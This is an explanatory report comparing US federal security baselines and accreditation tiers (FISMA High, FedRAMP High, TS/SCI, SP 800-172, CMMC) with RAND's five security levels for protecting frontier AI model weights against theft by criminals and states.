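# Federal security baselines and the RAND security levels for AI model weights

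## What is being compared

Before a United States federal agency puts a computer system into service, a named official must approve it. Several schemes govern that approval. Most civilian systems fall under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), whose most demanding category is High. Commercial cloud services that agencies buy go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has its own High tier. Systems that hold classified information follow separate rules, up to those for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), intelligence material under the strictest handling rules in wide use. Any of these levels can be called an "accreditation tier", after the older word for such an approval.

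In 2024 RAND, a non-profit research organization, proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the weights of the most advanced AI models. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND (2024) lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one measure for SL4, and protection equivalent to that required for TS/SCI as one measure for SL5. But the federal tiers and the RAND levels measure different things, so this overlap doesn't show that the government already has an SL5 tier under another name.

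### Model weights, and why a state would steal them

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them using very large amounts of data until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold the model's capabilities. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, fill terabytes of storage.

Training a model costs far more than running it, which makes stealing the weights appealing. For models from 2023, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to run a model for a thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief doesn't need the data, computing power or research that went into training, only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which the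 weights themselves may reveal.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machines and cannot take that copy back. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

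A state therefore has two reasons to try to steal model weights. It could give its own industry the product of a rival's investment, and it could gain capabilities that matter to national security, such as in cyber operations, without the developer's restrictions.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a developer's other secrets. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Weights take up terabytes, which are harder to move unnoticed, and few tasks require anyone to read the whole file. This focus also limits RAND's levels to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, leaving out tampering, outages and misuse through the developer's own service.

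### How a federal system gets approved

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides it into seven steps, which are mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else.

After a preparatory step, the agency categorizes the system by the harm that a failure would do. It then selects controls, which are numbered security requirements in NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, such as SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". The agency starts with the NIST baseline for the system's impact level, which is a preselected set of controls, and tailors it. Special kinds of system may also have an overlay, a document that adds, removes or tightens controls in a baseline.

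Once the agency has put the controls in place, an assessor tests whether they are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. An authorizing official uses the results to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a decision called the authorization. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

An official who authorizes a system accepts its remaining risk on behalf of the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. Two systems in the same tier may carry quite different remaining risks, because their agencies tailored the baseline differently or because one official tolerated more risk than the other. The authorization covers only the hardware, software and staff inside a defined authorization boundary, so it does not cover a copy of the same data outside that boundary.

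### Civilian systems and national security systems

Federal law puts national security systems under different management from other federal systems. FISMA, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, defines a national security system as one that an agency, its contractor or another organization on its behalf uses or operates, and that meets either of two tests. A system meets the first test if its function involves intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. It meets the second if it is protected at all times by procedures for classified information.

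The statute does not count routine administrative applications, such as payroll, as critical to a mission. "Civilian" is therefore a loose label for the remaining systems, since they can include an unclassified payroll system at a military department.

Who writes the rules depends on whether a system is civilian or a national security system. For civilian systems, the White House's Office of Management and Budget oversees policy and the Department of Homeland Security helps carry it out. Section 3553, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2018), exempts national security systems from most of those powers, leaving little more than oversight of compliance and an annual report to Congress. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, issues a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, on how to categorize these systems and choose their controls. CSIAC's *Build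 and Operate a Trusted DoWIN*, a November 2025 chart of the Defense Department's cybersecurity policies, lists CNSSI 1253 next to NIST's publications.

Both regimes nevertheless draw their controls from SP 800-53, which makes it possible to compare them control by control. NIST developed its framework with the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the same committee so that one agency could accept another's assessments.

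By default, FISMA does not cover an AI company's own servers. It covers them, and the model weights they hold, only if an agency uses the servers or the company runs them on an agency's behalf, regardless of how valuable the weights are. The company may still adopt the federal framework voluntarily, and selling a service to an agency may bring part of its infrastructure within an authorization.

### Harm, damage and attackers

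FISMA calls for protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach would cause. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, which NIST has not replaced, turns this into a rating. It separately rates the potential impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is Low if the adverse effect would be limited, Moderate if serious, and High if severe or catastrophic. High impacts include an organization losing the ability to perform one of its primary functions, major financial loss, and loss of life. For each of these three objectives, a system takes the highest rating among the kinds of information it holds. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, a High rating on any one objective makes the whole system High.

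Classification applies to information, wherever it is stored. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage to national security that its disclosure could be expected to cause. They do not consider the damage that tampering or an outage could cause.

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. It then defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against the class with the same number. These definitions don't depend on the value of the asset, and RAND leaves open which models should have which level.

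A payroll system and a set of model weights show how far apart these ratings can be. Suppose that a federal agency runs a payroll service for several departments and also holds the weights of a frontier model. In the notation of FIPS 199, where SC stands for security category, a reasonable agency might arrive at:

SC payroll system = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

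SC model weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

Falsified payroll records could cause major financial loss, and a long outage could leave whole departments unpaid. For the weights, disclosure alone would do the damage. Both systems are rated High and start from the same baseline. Yet the payroll service mostly has to withstand fraudsters, extortionists and the occasional dishonest clerk, while the weights may attract a foreign intelligence service prepared to spend years trying to steal them. Both ratings are correct, because they are based on the size of the potential loss, regardless of the attacker's strength.

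Classifying material does not establish how much effort an attacker will put into stealing it. Suppose that the payroll file lists undercover officers, and that officials grade both it and the weights Secret. Foreign services would now want both, but not necessarily with the same urgency. RAND distinguishes even a single state's operations by the effort behind them. OC4 covers standard operations, which a leading institution can mount more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the handful to which the most capable states give top priority. Material marked Secret could be the target of either kind of operation.

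Federal practice does take attackers into account. NIST tells agencies to use security categories together with information about threats and vulnerabilities. In its risk management framework, NIST lists impact as one of four risk factors, alongside threats, vulnerabilities and likelihood, and expects agencies to draw on risk assessments when they categorize systems. An agency that fears a hostile state can add controls to its baseline. But these additions vary from one system to the next, and the label High does not show whether a system has them.

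Information whose loss would be disastrous also tends to attract capable attackers. This rough correlation helps in guessing who will attack, but it doesn't ensure that they will fail.

### Three senses of "correspond"

The claim that a federal tier "corresponds" to a security level can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

A tier can correspond to SL5 in the sense that it requires **the same controls**. The main attraction of this method is that anyone with both documents can check the match, but a count of matching items can mislead. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, excellent network defences achieve little if there is a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights. A tier could therefore match almost every item and still leave an attacker a way in. RAND also describes its lists as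 "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so even a perfect match would reproduce only what its experts estimated to be the minimum.

One comparison is whether a federal baseline and a RAND security level were designed to stop **the same adversary**. RAND based its lists of measures on the adversary. It estimated which classes of operation could feasibly carry out each attack, and generally placed the measures against an attack at the lowest level where the attack becomes feasible. A federal baseline starts from the potential harm, so its impact level doesn't show which adversary it was meant to stop. That requires other evidence, such as a statement by its drafters about the threats they assumed. Even designers who have the right adversary in mind can underestimate what it can do.

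**The same results.** A tier corresponds to SL5 in this last sense if systems that meet it have withstood the operations that SL5 is supposed to stop. This is what the owner of the weights wants to know. It also comes closest to RAND's own approach, which defines each level by what a system should thwart and treats the lists of measures as an estimate of how to achieve that.

The evidence is poorest on how systems perform against real attacks. A successful theft shows that a particular system failed, though it may take work to establish whether the tier's requirements or their execution were at fault. The absence of a known theft shows much less. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a system may also have stayed intact because no capable state seriously tried to breach it. In 2024, RAND judged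 that SL5 was not yet achievable, so there was no SL5 system to compare with an accredited one.

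## RAND's five security levels for model weights

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report based mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security and six in other senior roles. Six were government employees who specialized in information security for national security. The others were security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats (attacks by an organization's own staff).

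RAND's five security levels are expert estimates, and they are only as reliable as the experts' knowledge of what states can do. RAND did not test the levels by building a system to one of them and attacking it.

### Five classes of operation, five levels

| Level | What a system at this level does | Upper end of the resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
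| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but significant access |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people from various professions, one year, $10 million |
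| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

These budgets cover only the operation itself. OC4 and OC5 operations can also use state resources, such as legal cover and the means to intercept communications, and an OC5 operation draws on infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. Cost is therefore a poor guide to what a state will attempt. An analyst might price a method for remotely taking over the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less.

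RAND words its definition of SL5 more weakly than its definition of SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations. For SL5, it need only be plausible to claim that the system thwarts most top-priority ones. RAND doesn't quantify "likely" or "most". A system could lose its weights to one top-priority operation and still have met the definition of SL5. A federal tier can therefore give SL5 protection without being impenetrable, but there must be good reason to think it would stop more top-priority operations than it lets through.

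### From attacks to defences

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. Four categories cover digital break-ins: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (for example through wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

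RAND generally listed an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely, and when several experts testified to attacks that had never become public.

The experts then estimated the chance that a single operation of each class would succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus any specific defence that the attack has to overcome. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even if further steps remained. The scores also reflected whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

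A measure against a given vector enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. The scores for two kinds of human intelligence show how this works:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Candidate placement means training an agent to become a strong applicant for a sensitive job. Under the rule, defences against bribery begin at SL3 and defences against planted candidates at SL4. The listed measures fit this pattern. SL3 includes background checks on all employees, with extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. SL4 adds a programme comparable to the US one for people who work with nuclear weapons. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5.

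The 20 percent threshold is only a convention. If a vector has a 15 percent chance of success, which scores 1, and ten operations try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. It revised the levels over several rounds of consultation, partly so that some defences would still hold if others failed, rather than applying the rule mechanically.

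The scores are least certain for the most capable attackers, the ones that matter for SL5. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published figures are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. Opinions were fairly close on OC1 to OC3 but further apart on OC4 and OC5. Experts differed especially over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from such things as a device's timing or emissions, and over how many attackers have a ready supply of zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the product's maker. RAND warned that its assessments might underestimate the threat, since capable attackers probably have methods that outside experts have never seen.

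### The SL4 benchmark

RAND sets a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates a system needs at minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. By SL3, even authorized staff can work with the weights only in ways that make copying difficult, such as through restricted software or on an isolated network.

At SL4, the weights stay in a protected setup that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. The setup may be a single machine or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, the restrictions apply even to its connection with the company's own offices. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though a more specialized service might.

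Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, limits how fast data can leave the setup. RAND suggests capping the total at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it says this threshold needs more research. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the cap would be 50 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. But a thief may not need the whole file, because a model can still perform well after compression to four bits per weight, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. A thief who needed only 100 gigabytes could copy them in two years. RAND therefore advises developers who set such limits to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would reduce the cap in this example to 5 gigabytes a year.

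SL4 uses confidential computing to protect the weights while a processor is using them. Rate limits do little against an attacker who can read the weights at that point. In confidential computing, the processor has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that holds the decryption key and runs only code the developer has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answer. RAND also wants the environment to withstand physical tampering, which the versions in graphics processors did not do in 2024. RAND listed confidential computing as "when available" because the technology was not yet ready for production.

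Guards and electronic systems also prevent any one or two people from entering the protected setup without further approval. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless modules from the machines, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Every outside connection runs through simple, specialized hardware that can't execute arbitrary code. The security team has about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of state attackers, and some members can find zero-days themselves. To test the isolation, the team runs software inside the setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself out to the internet.

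SL4 also calls for four independent security layers, up from two at SL3, and SL5 calls for eight. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. The layers are meant to withstand attackers with enough zero-days to get through several defences.

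If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of defeating all of them is 1 in 16 with four layers and 1 in 256 with eight. This calculation fails if an administrator can switch off several layers at once, so a developer can't reach SL5 just by adding more products of the same kind. RAND gives no calculation behind the numbers four and eight.

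### The SL5 benchmark

At SL5, every copy of the weights is in one of two places. The first is a completely isolated network, from which information, even on paper, leaves only rarely and after strict review by several people. Any storage device used to carry information out can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave per month.

That monthly limit is looser than the SL4 cap for models smaller than 12 terabytes. For a one-terabyte model, it allows 600 gigabytes a year, twelve times what the SL4 cap would allow. The SL4 cap still applies to network connections, because the levels are cumulative. But for data that leaves on a disc, the protection of a smaller model depends mainly on the people who approve each transfer.

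The second place is a device that RAND proposed but that, to its knowledge, did not yet exist. It would be a hardware security module for model weights. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that hold cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. The new device could run the model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), but it would have no way to output the weights. RAND thought this far more robust than the other approaches in its report. It expected developers to train models in the isolated network, load the weights into these devices there, and take only the devices out to serve customers.

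RAND's requirement that the device's enclosure meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" appears to contain an error, since that federal standard for cryptographic modules has only four levels. RAND also recommends seeking guidance from national security agencies, because meeting the standard may not be enough.

SL5 adds armed guards and bars anyone from working with the system alone. Staff inspect the equipment frequently, such as weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. Engineers mathematically verify the hardware components that the weights' security depends on. Software comes from the developer or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. Executives and people who handle sensitive material receive personal protection, which makes it harder for an attacker to threaten them.

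Two further SL5 rules give up availability to protect secrecy. If staff lose a key to the weights, the data is lost for good, because the developer keeps no means of recovery. Staff must also follow the security rules during an outage, even if breaking them would restore service faster. A federal agency could find these rules hard to accept for a system rated High for availability. SL5's priorities differ here from those of a federal baseline, so an agency could not reach SL5 simply by adding more controls.

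### Government standards inside the levels

RAND draws on government guidance at every level. SL1 to SL4 each require a successive stage of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide to moving towards a network that trusts no user or device by default. SL2 adds NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. SL3 is the first level to include standards written to protect government information. It includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent", which are requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It also includes the "future implementation" of Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Defense Department was still defining in 2024. The department intended Level 3 to protect such information from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded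 attackers, usually states. RAND expected it to be useful against persistent attackers who are not states, and placed it below SL4, the level meant for state operations.

At SL4, the developer implements controls "commensurate with" those that FedRAMP High requires, but RAND does not require FedRAMP certification. RAND lists this measure under risk and security assessments, alongside attempts to smuggle weights out. It cites a 2017 FedRAMP blog post for the content of the standard.

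At SL5, any system that holds the weights or has access to them needs protection equivalent to that required for TS/SCI. RAND refers to the technical specifications for a SCIF, a government-approved room or building for such intelligence material. RAND says that these specifications contain only some of the relevant requirements and that developers should consult government bodies for the rest, but that government accreditation is "not necessary".

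For both FedRAMP High and TS/SCI, RAND adopts the protective measures but does not require the official approval. A developer could satisfy the item by implementing every control, even without an authorization. An authorization alone would not show that the developer satisfies the item, because the official who granted it may have accepted a gap that matters for model weights.

Meeting one of these standards is also not enough to reach the level that contains it. FedRAMP High is one of 41 measures that SL4 adds to SL3 in RAND's overview, and TS/SCI protection is one of 17 that SL5 adds to SL4. A cloud provider that met FedRAMP High in full but had no hardware limit on output would still be well short of SL4. An intruder who took over the right account could copy the weights as fast as the network allowed.

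SL4 and SL5 also don't correspond neatly to unclassified and classified federal systems. Some measures in SP 800-171 and CMMC already appear at SL1 or SL2, and RAND considers them necessary from that level up. SL4 also borrows from classified practice. Besides the nuclear personnel programme, it includes an insider threat programme comparable to what the government requires for handling classified data.

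### How far the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3, such as whether to add or remove a few measures, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to protect against all attackers, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

If SL3 measures are enough to stop an OC5 operation, a well-run federal system might already provide SL5 protection, and most of RAND's SL5 list would be unnecessary. If nothing hinders such an operation, no federal tier provides SL5 protection, and neither would a system that satisfied RAND's whole list. The SL5 benchmark is a compromise between such views, and an expert who holds either one would have little reason to use it as the test.

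The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND does not say which experts took which side, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the resistance came from people at AI companies, who would have to work under the restrictions, or from people with more experience of state attackers.

Experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless this number fell sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For SL3, RAND settled on at most 100 people who may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

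Experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. The disagreement may depend partly on how much the developer includes in the protected setup. For a one-terabyte model, the suggested SL4 cap of 5 percent of the model's size a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 300 English words, a second. That may be enough for a single server with few users, but if the setup is a data centre full of servers, all of its customers would have to share that allowance.

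The experts overwhelmingly agreed on two points. They wanted modern, well-implemented security infrastructure, without which a security team can't properly monitor its systems or respond to incidents. They also regarded confidential computing as the strategic next step.

### Was SL5 achievable?

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some SL5 measures therefore still had to be developed, although RAND had excluded any that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The main thing missing was a device to make serving customers safe. A developer can keep a model on an isolated network while training it, but a commercial model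 has to answer requests from outside.

There is little evidence about progress since then. The speaker in *Security*, a later talk on data centres and model weights hosted by FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that companies don't publish such information. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, the non-profit SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies can adopt. The task force published a first draft in 2026, but none of this evidence shows that anyone has built an SL5 system.

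### A separate scale for algorithmic insights

The five levels cover only theft of the weights, not theft of the methods developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second RAND scale for these methods. The paper uses "algorithmic insights" to mean new techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to train a model.

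The new scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same five classes of attacking operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". They consulted 20 experts, partly through a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to insights, including leaks through former employees and people reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

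Insights are harder to protect because an engineer can explain an important idea in a short conversation, so limiting how many gigabytes leave a building does little to contain it. The experts in the workshop considered human intelligence the most serious threat, including what employees unintentionally reveal at a conference or a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely chiefly on compartmentalization, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At ISL4 and ISL5, this involves isolated facilities with shielding against electromagnetic leaks, personnel vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

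Each insight level builds on protection for the underlying models, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But a developer may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for WSL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. If the company is wrong about this, a rival with enough computing power could learn its methods and train a comparable model without stealing the weights.

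## The FISMA High baseline and the federal requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats

NIST built the federal baselines around potential harm. Its published assumptions show that it left each agency to deal separately with certain conditions, including insiders and advanced persistent threats (APTs). Other federal requirements explicitly target APTs. They apply to contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, and the Defense Department has suspended the programme that was going to check compliance.

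### From three ratings to one baseline

FISMA and a White House budget office circular require federal agencies to use a minimum set of controls from NIST's catalogue. NIST sets out the baselines in SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An agency starts from the baseline that matches the highest of the system's three FIPS 199 ratings, for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

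NIST sets a system's baseline by its highest rating across the three security objectives because a breach of one usually affects the others. For the same reason, NIST doesn't sort its controls by objective, and it has no special baseline for a system whose only grave risk is disclosure, as is nearly the case for frontier model weights.

The baselines grow quickly from one level to the next. The counts below include base controls and enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen a base control. The last column covers only the account management control (AC-2) and its enhancements.

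| Baseline | Controls and enhancements | Those for account management |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 1 |
| Moderate | 287 | 7 |
| High | 370 | 9 |

For account management, the High baseline adds two enhancements to Moderate. One restricts the circumstances in which people may use an account, and the other has staff watch accounts for unusual activity. The catalogue holds roughly a thousand controls and enhancements, and High leaves out more than half of them, including two-person approval and one-way data links. An agency can add any of the omitted controls and enhancements.

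NIST last corrected the current baselines on December 10, 2020 (NIST, 2020). It updates the control catalogue, SP 800-53, more often, and revised it in 2025 to address the security of software patches and updates. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST said this revision was part of an effort to issue standards "at the pace of technology" (quoted in Biometric Update, *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security*). But a new control doesn't automatically join a baseline. NIST changes the baselines only after a public review meant to build consensus.

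NIST describes the controls in the baselines as "state-of-the-practice protection measures", which is a reasonable standard for rules that thousands of ordinary systems must follow. But it suggests that the baselines fall short of SL5, because RAND judged in 2024 that standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

### What tailoring can change

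NIST calls its baselines, including the High baseline, a starting point and expects agencies to tailor them, which can mean removing, replacing or adding controls.

The payroll service and the model weights were both rated High, but for different reasons. NIST lists 56 controls and enhancements that support only one of the three objectives: 39 support only availability, 10 only confidentiality and 7 only integrity. If a system has a lower rating for that objective, the agency may use the lower baseline's version of the control, or drop the control if the lower baseline doesn't include it. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

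The weights rated only Moderate for availability. Their agency could therefore drop CP-2(5), which calls for plans to keep essential functions running with little or no interruption. The payroll service rated Moderate for confidentiality, so its agency could drop MP-6(1), under which staff approve, track and verify the destruction of storage media. Both systems would still be High, but with different controls. For the weights, this tailoring would bring the federal system a little closer to RAND's priorities, since SL5 gives up availability to protect secrecy.

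Other changes could weaken security. An agency may replace a control that is infeasible, too expensive or disruptive with a "compensating" control that offers comparable protection. NIST suggests that a small organization might use more frequent audits or stronger personnel screening instead of separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. This would be sensible in many offices, but an audit might discover a bribed administrator only after a copy of the model weights had been stolen, when it would be too late to get it back.

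NIST limits agencies' freedom to change the baseline. They may not remove controls arbitrarily or drop those that a law or policy requires. They have to account for every control in the baseline, record why they left any out and have the responsible officials approve the plan. However, they may consider cost, schedule and performance. A system labelled High can therefore end up weaker than the printed baseline or much stronger.

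### How two systems can comply with the same control

Even two agencies that keep every control can end up with very different protection, because many controls include values that each organization sets for itself unless a law, directive or policy prescribes them. NIST calls these values organization-defined parameters. Minimum password length is one example (Lubell).

AC-2(12), one of the two account management enhancements that appear only in the High baseline, requires an organization to monitor accounts for atypical usage and report any it finds. The organization decides what counts as atypical and who receives the report, so the control's effect can depend heavily on those choices.

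Suppose two agencies each hold a model with one terabyte of weights. One defines atypical usage as a login from abroad or between midnight and 5 a.m., and sends its reports to the help desk. The other also counts any account that reads more than one gigabyte of the weights in a day, and sends its reports to security analysts on duty around the clock. An intruder then takes over an engineer's account and uses a computer inside the country to copy the weights during office hours. The first agency's monitoring works as designed but produces no report, while the second agency's analysts get an alert after the intruder has copied a thousandth of the weights.

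Both agencies comply with AC-2(12), because an assessor tests whether the monitoring does what the agency specified, and in both cases it does. A careful authorizing official could reject the weaker definition, but the High baseline doesn't require that. The number of controls two systems share can therefore be a poor guide to whether they would stop the same thief.

### What NIST says its baselines leave out

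NIST states five assumptions behind the baselines: information stays in a system for some time, systems have several users, some of the information must be kept from other authorized users, systems are general-purpose and connected to networks, and the organization has the resources to implement the controls.

It then lists further conditions "that are not addressed in the baselines":

- "Insider threats exist within organizations."
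- An organization's systems process, store or transmit classified information.
- "Advanced persistent threats (APTs) exist within organizations."
- Laws, directives, regulations or policies call for specialized protection of the information.
- Systems communicate with others across different security domains, meaning areas with different security rules.

Where any of these conditions applies, NIST says that additional controls from the catalogue "are likely needed to ensure adequate protection".

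At least two of these conditions apply to the weights of a frontier model, because insiders and capable states could both plausibly try to steal them. A third applies if the developer keeps the weights in a protected setup and serves customers outside it. The condition on classified information applies only if officials classify the weights. By NIST's own account, then, the High baseline without additions is probably not adequate for frontier model weights. The impact level alone could not show this, because it does not identify the adversaries that the drafters left out.

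The baselines fall short of SL5 even if NIST's wording is read more narrowly. An APT that exists "within" an organization could mean an attacker who has already broken in, in which case NIST might still have meant the baselines to keep such attackers out. NIST also says that it considered the nature of threats as far as was feasible. But RAND asks for eight independent security layers at SL5 because it expects the strongest attackers to get through several of them, and controls chosen without planning for a state that already has a foothold don't meet that need.

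The baselines also include some defences against insiders and states, though NIST did not claim that together they would be enough. The Moderate and High baselines require agencies to disable the accounts of people who pose a high risk. According to *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a listing of the catalogue on the third-party reference site myctrl.tools, all three baselines include training staff to recognize insider threats, but none includes training on APTs. A High system may still have strong protection against a state, but its owner would have to show which controls the agency added to the baseline.

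### SP 800-171 and SP 800-172

NIST wrote separate requirements for contractors and other non-federal organizations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified government information that the holder must still protect, such as technical drawings for a weapon. The basic requirements are in SP 800-171. The Defense Department still uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements, although NIST has published Revision 3.

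SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171 with "enhanced" requirements against the APT, for CUI that belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. The current edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), replaced the first edition of February 2021. NIST released it on May 13, 2026 as Revision 3, skipping Revisions 1 and 2 to match the current revision number of SP 800-171. It expands the requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains.

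The first edition had 35 enhanced requirements. In its *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, ComplianceForge counts 115 in the new edition and says they go beyond the High baseline. ComplianceForge sells compliance documents, so it has some interest in making the task look large, but its description fits NIST's position that the baselines need additions where APTs are a concern.

Few contractors are likely to face all the requirements. Pillitteri and Ross say there is "no expectation" that agencies will select every one. Each agency chooses according to its mission and its assessment of risk. A contractor could therefore truthfully claim to meet the SP 800-172 requirements in its contract after implementing only a small part of the document.

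NIST says that the enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 also support cyber resiliency, which broadly means the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. This matters a great deal for a company whose factory must continue producing aircraft parts, but less for protecting model weights. Resiliency measures that slow an intruder down, such as dividing up the network, are still valuable for weights, but recovery does little once a thief has a complete copy.

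### CMMC Level 3

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet the published requirements. It introduced CMMC in 2020 and cut it from five levels to three in 2021.

| CMMC level | Information covered | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information provided or generated under a federal contract | Basic safeguards, such as limits on who can use a system | The contractor |
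| 2 | CUI | 110 from SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor, or an authorized outside assessor every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs more protection against APTs | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | A government team every three years |

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, conducts the Level 3 assessment. A contractor must first pass the outside assessment for Level 2, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). After DIBCAC's assessment, the contractor must affirm every year that it still complies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

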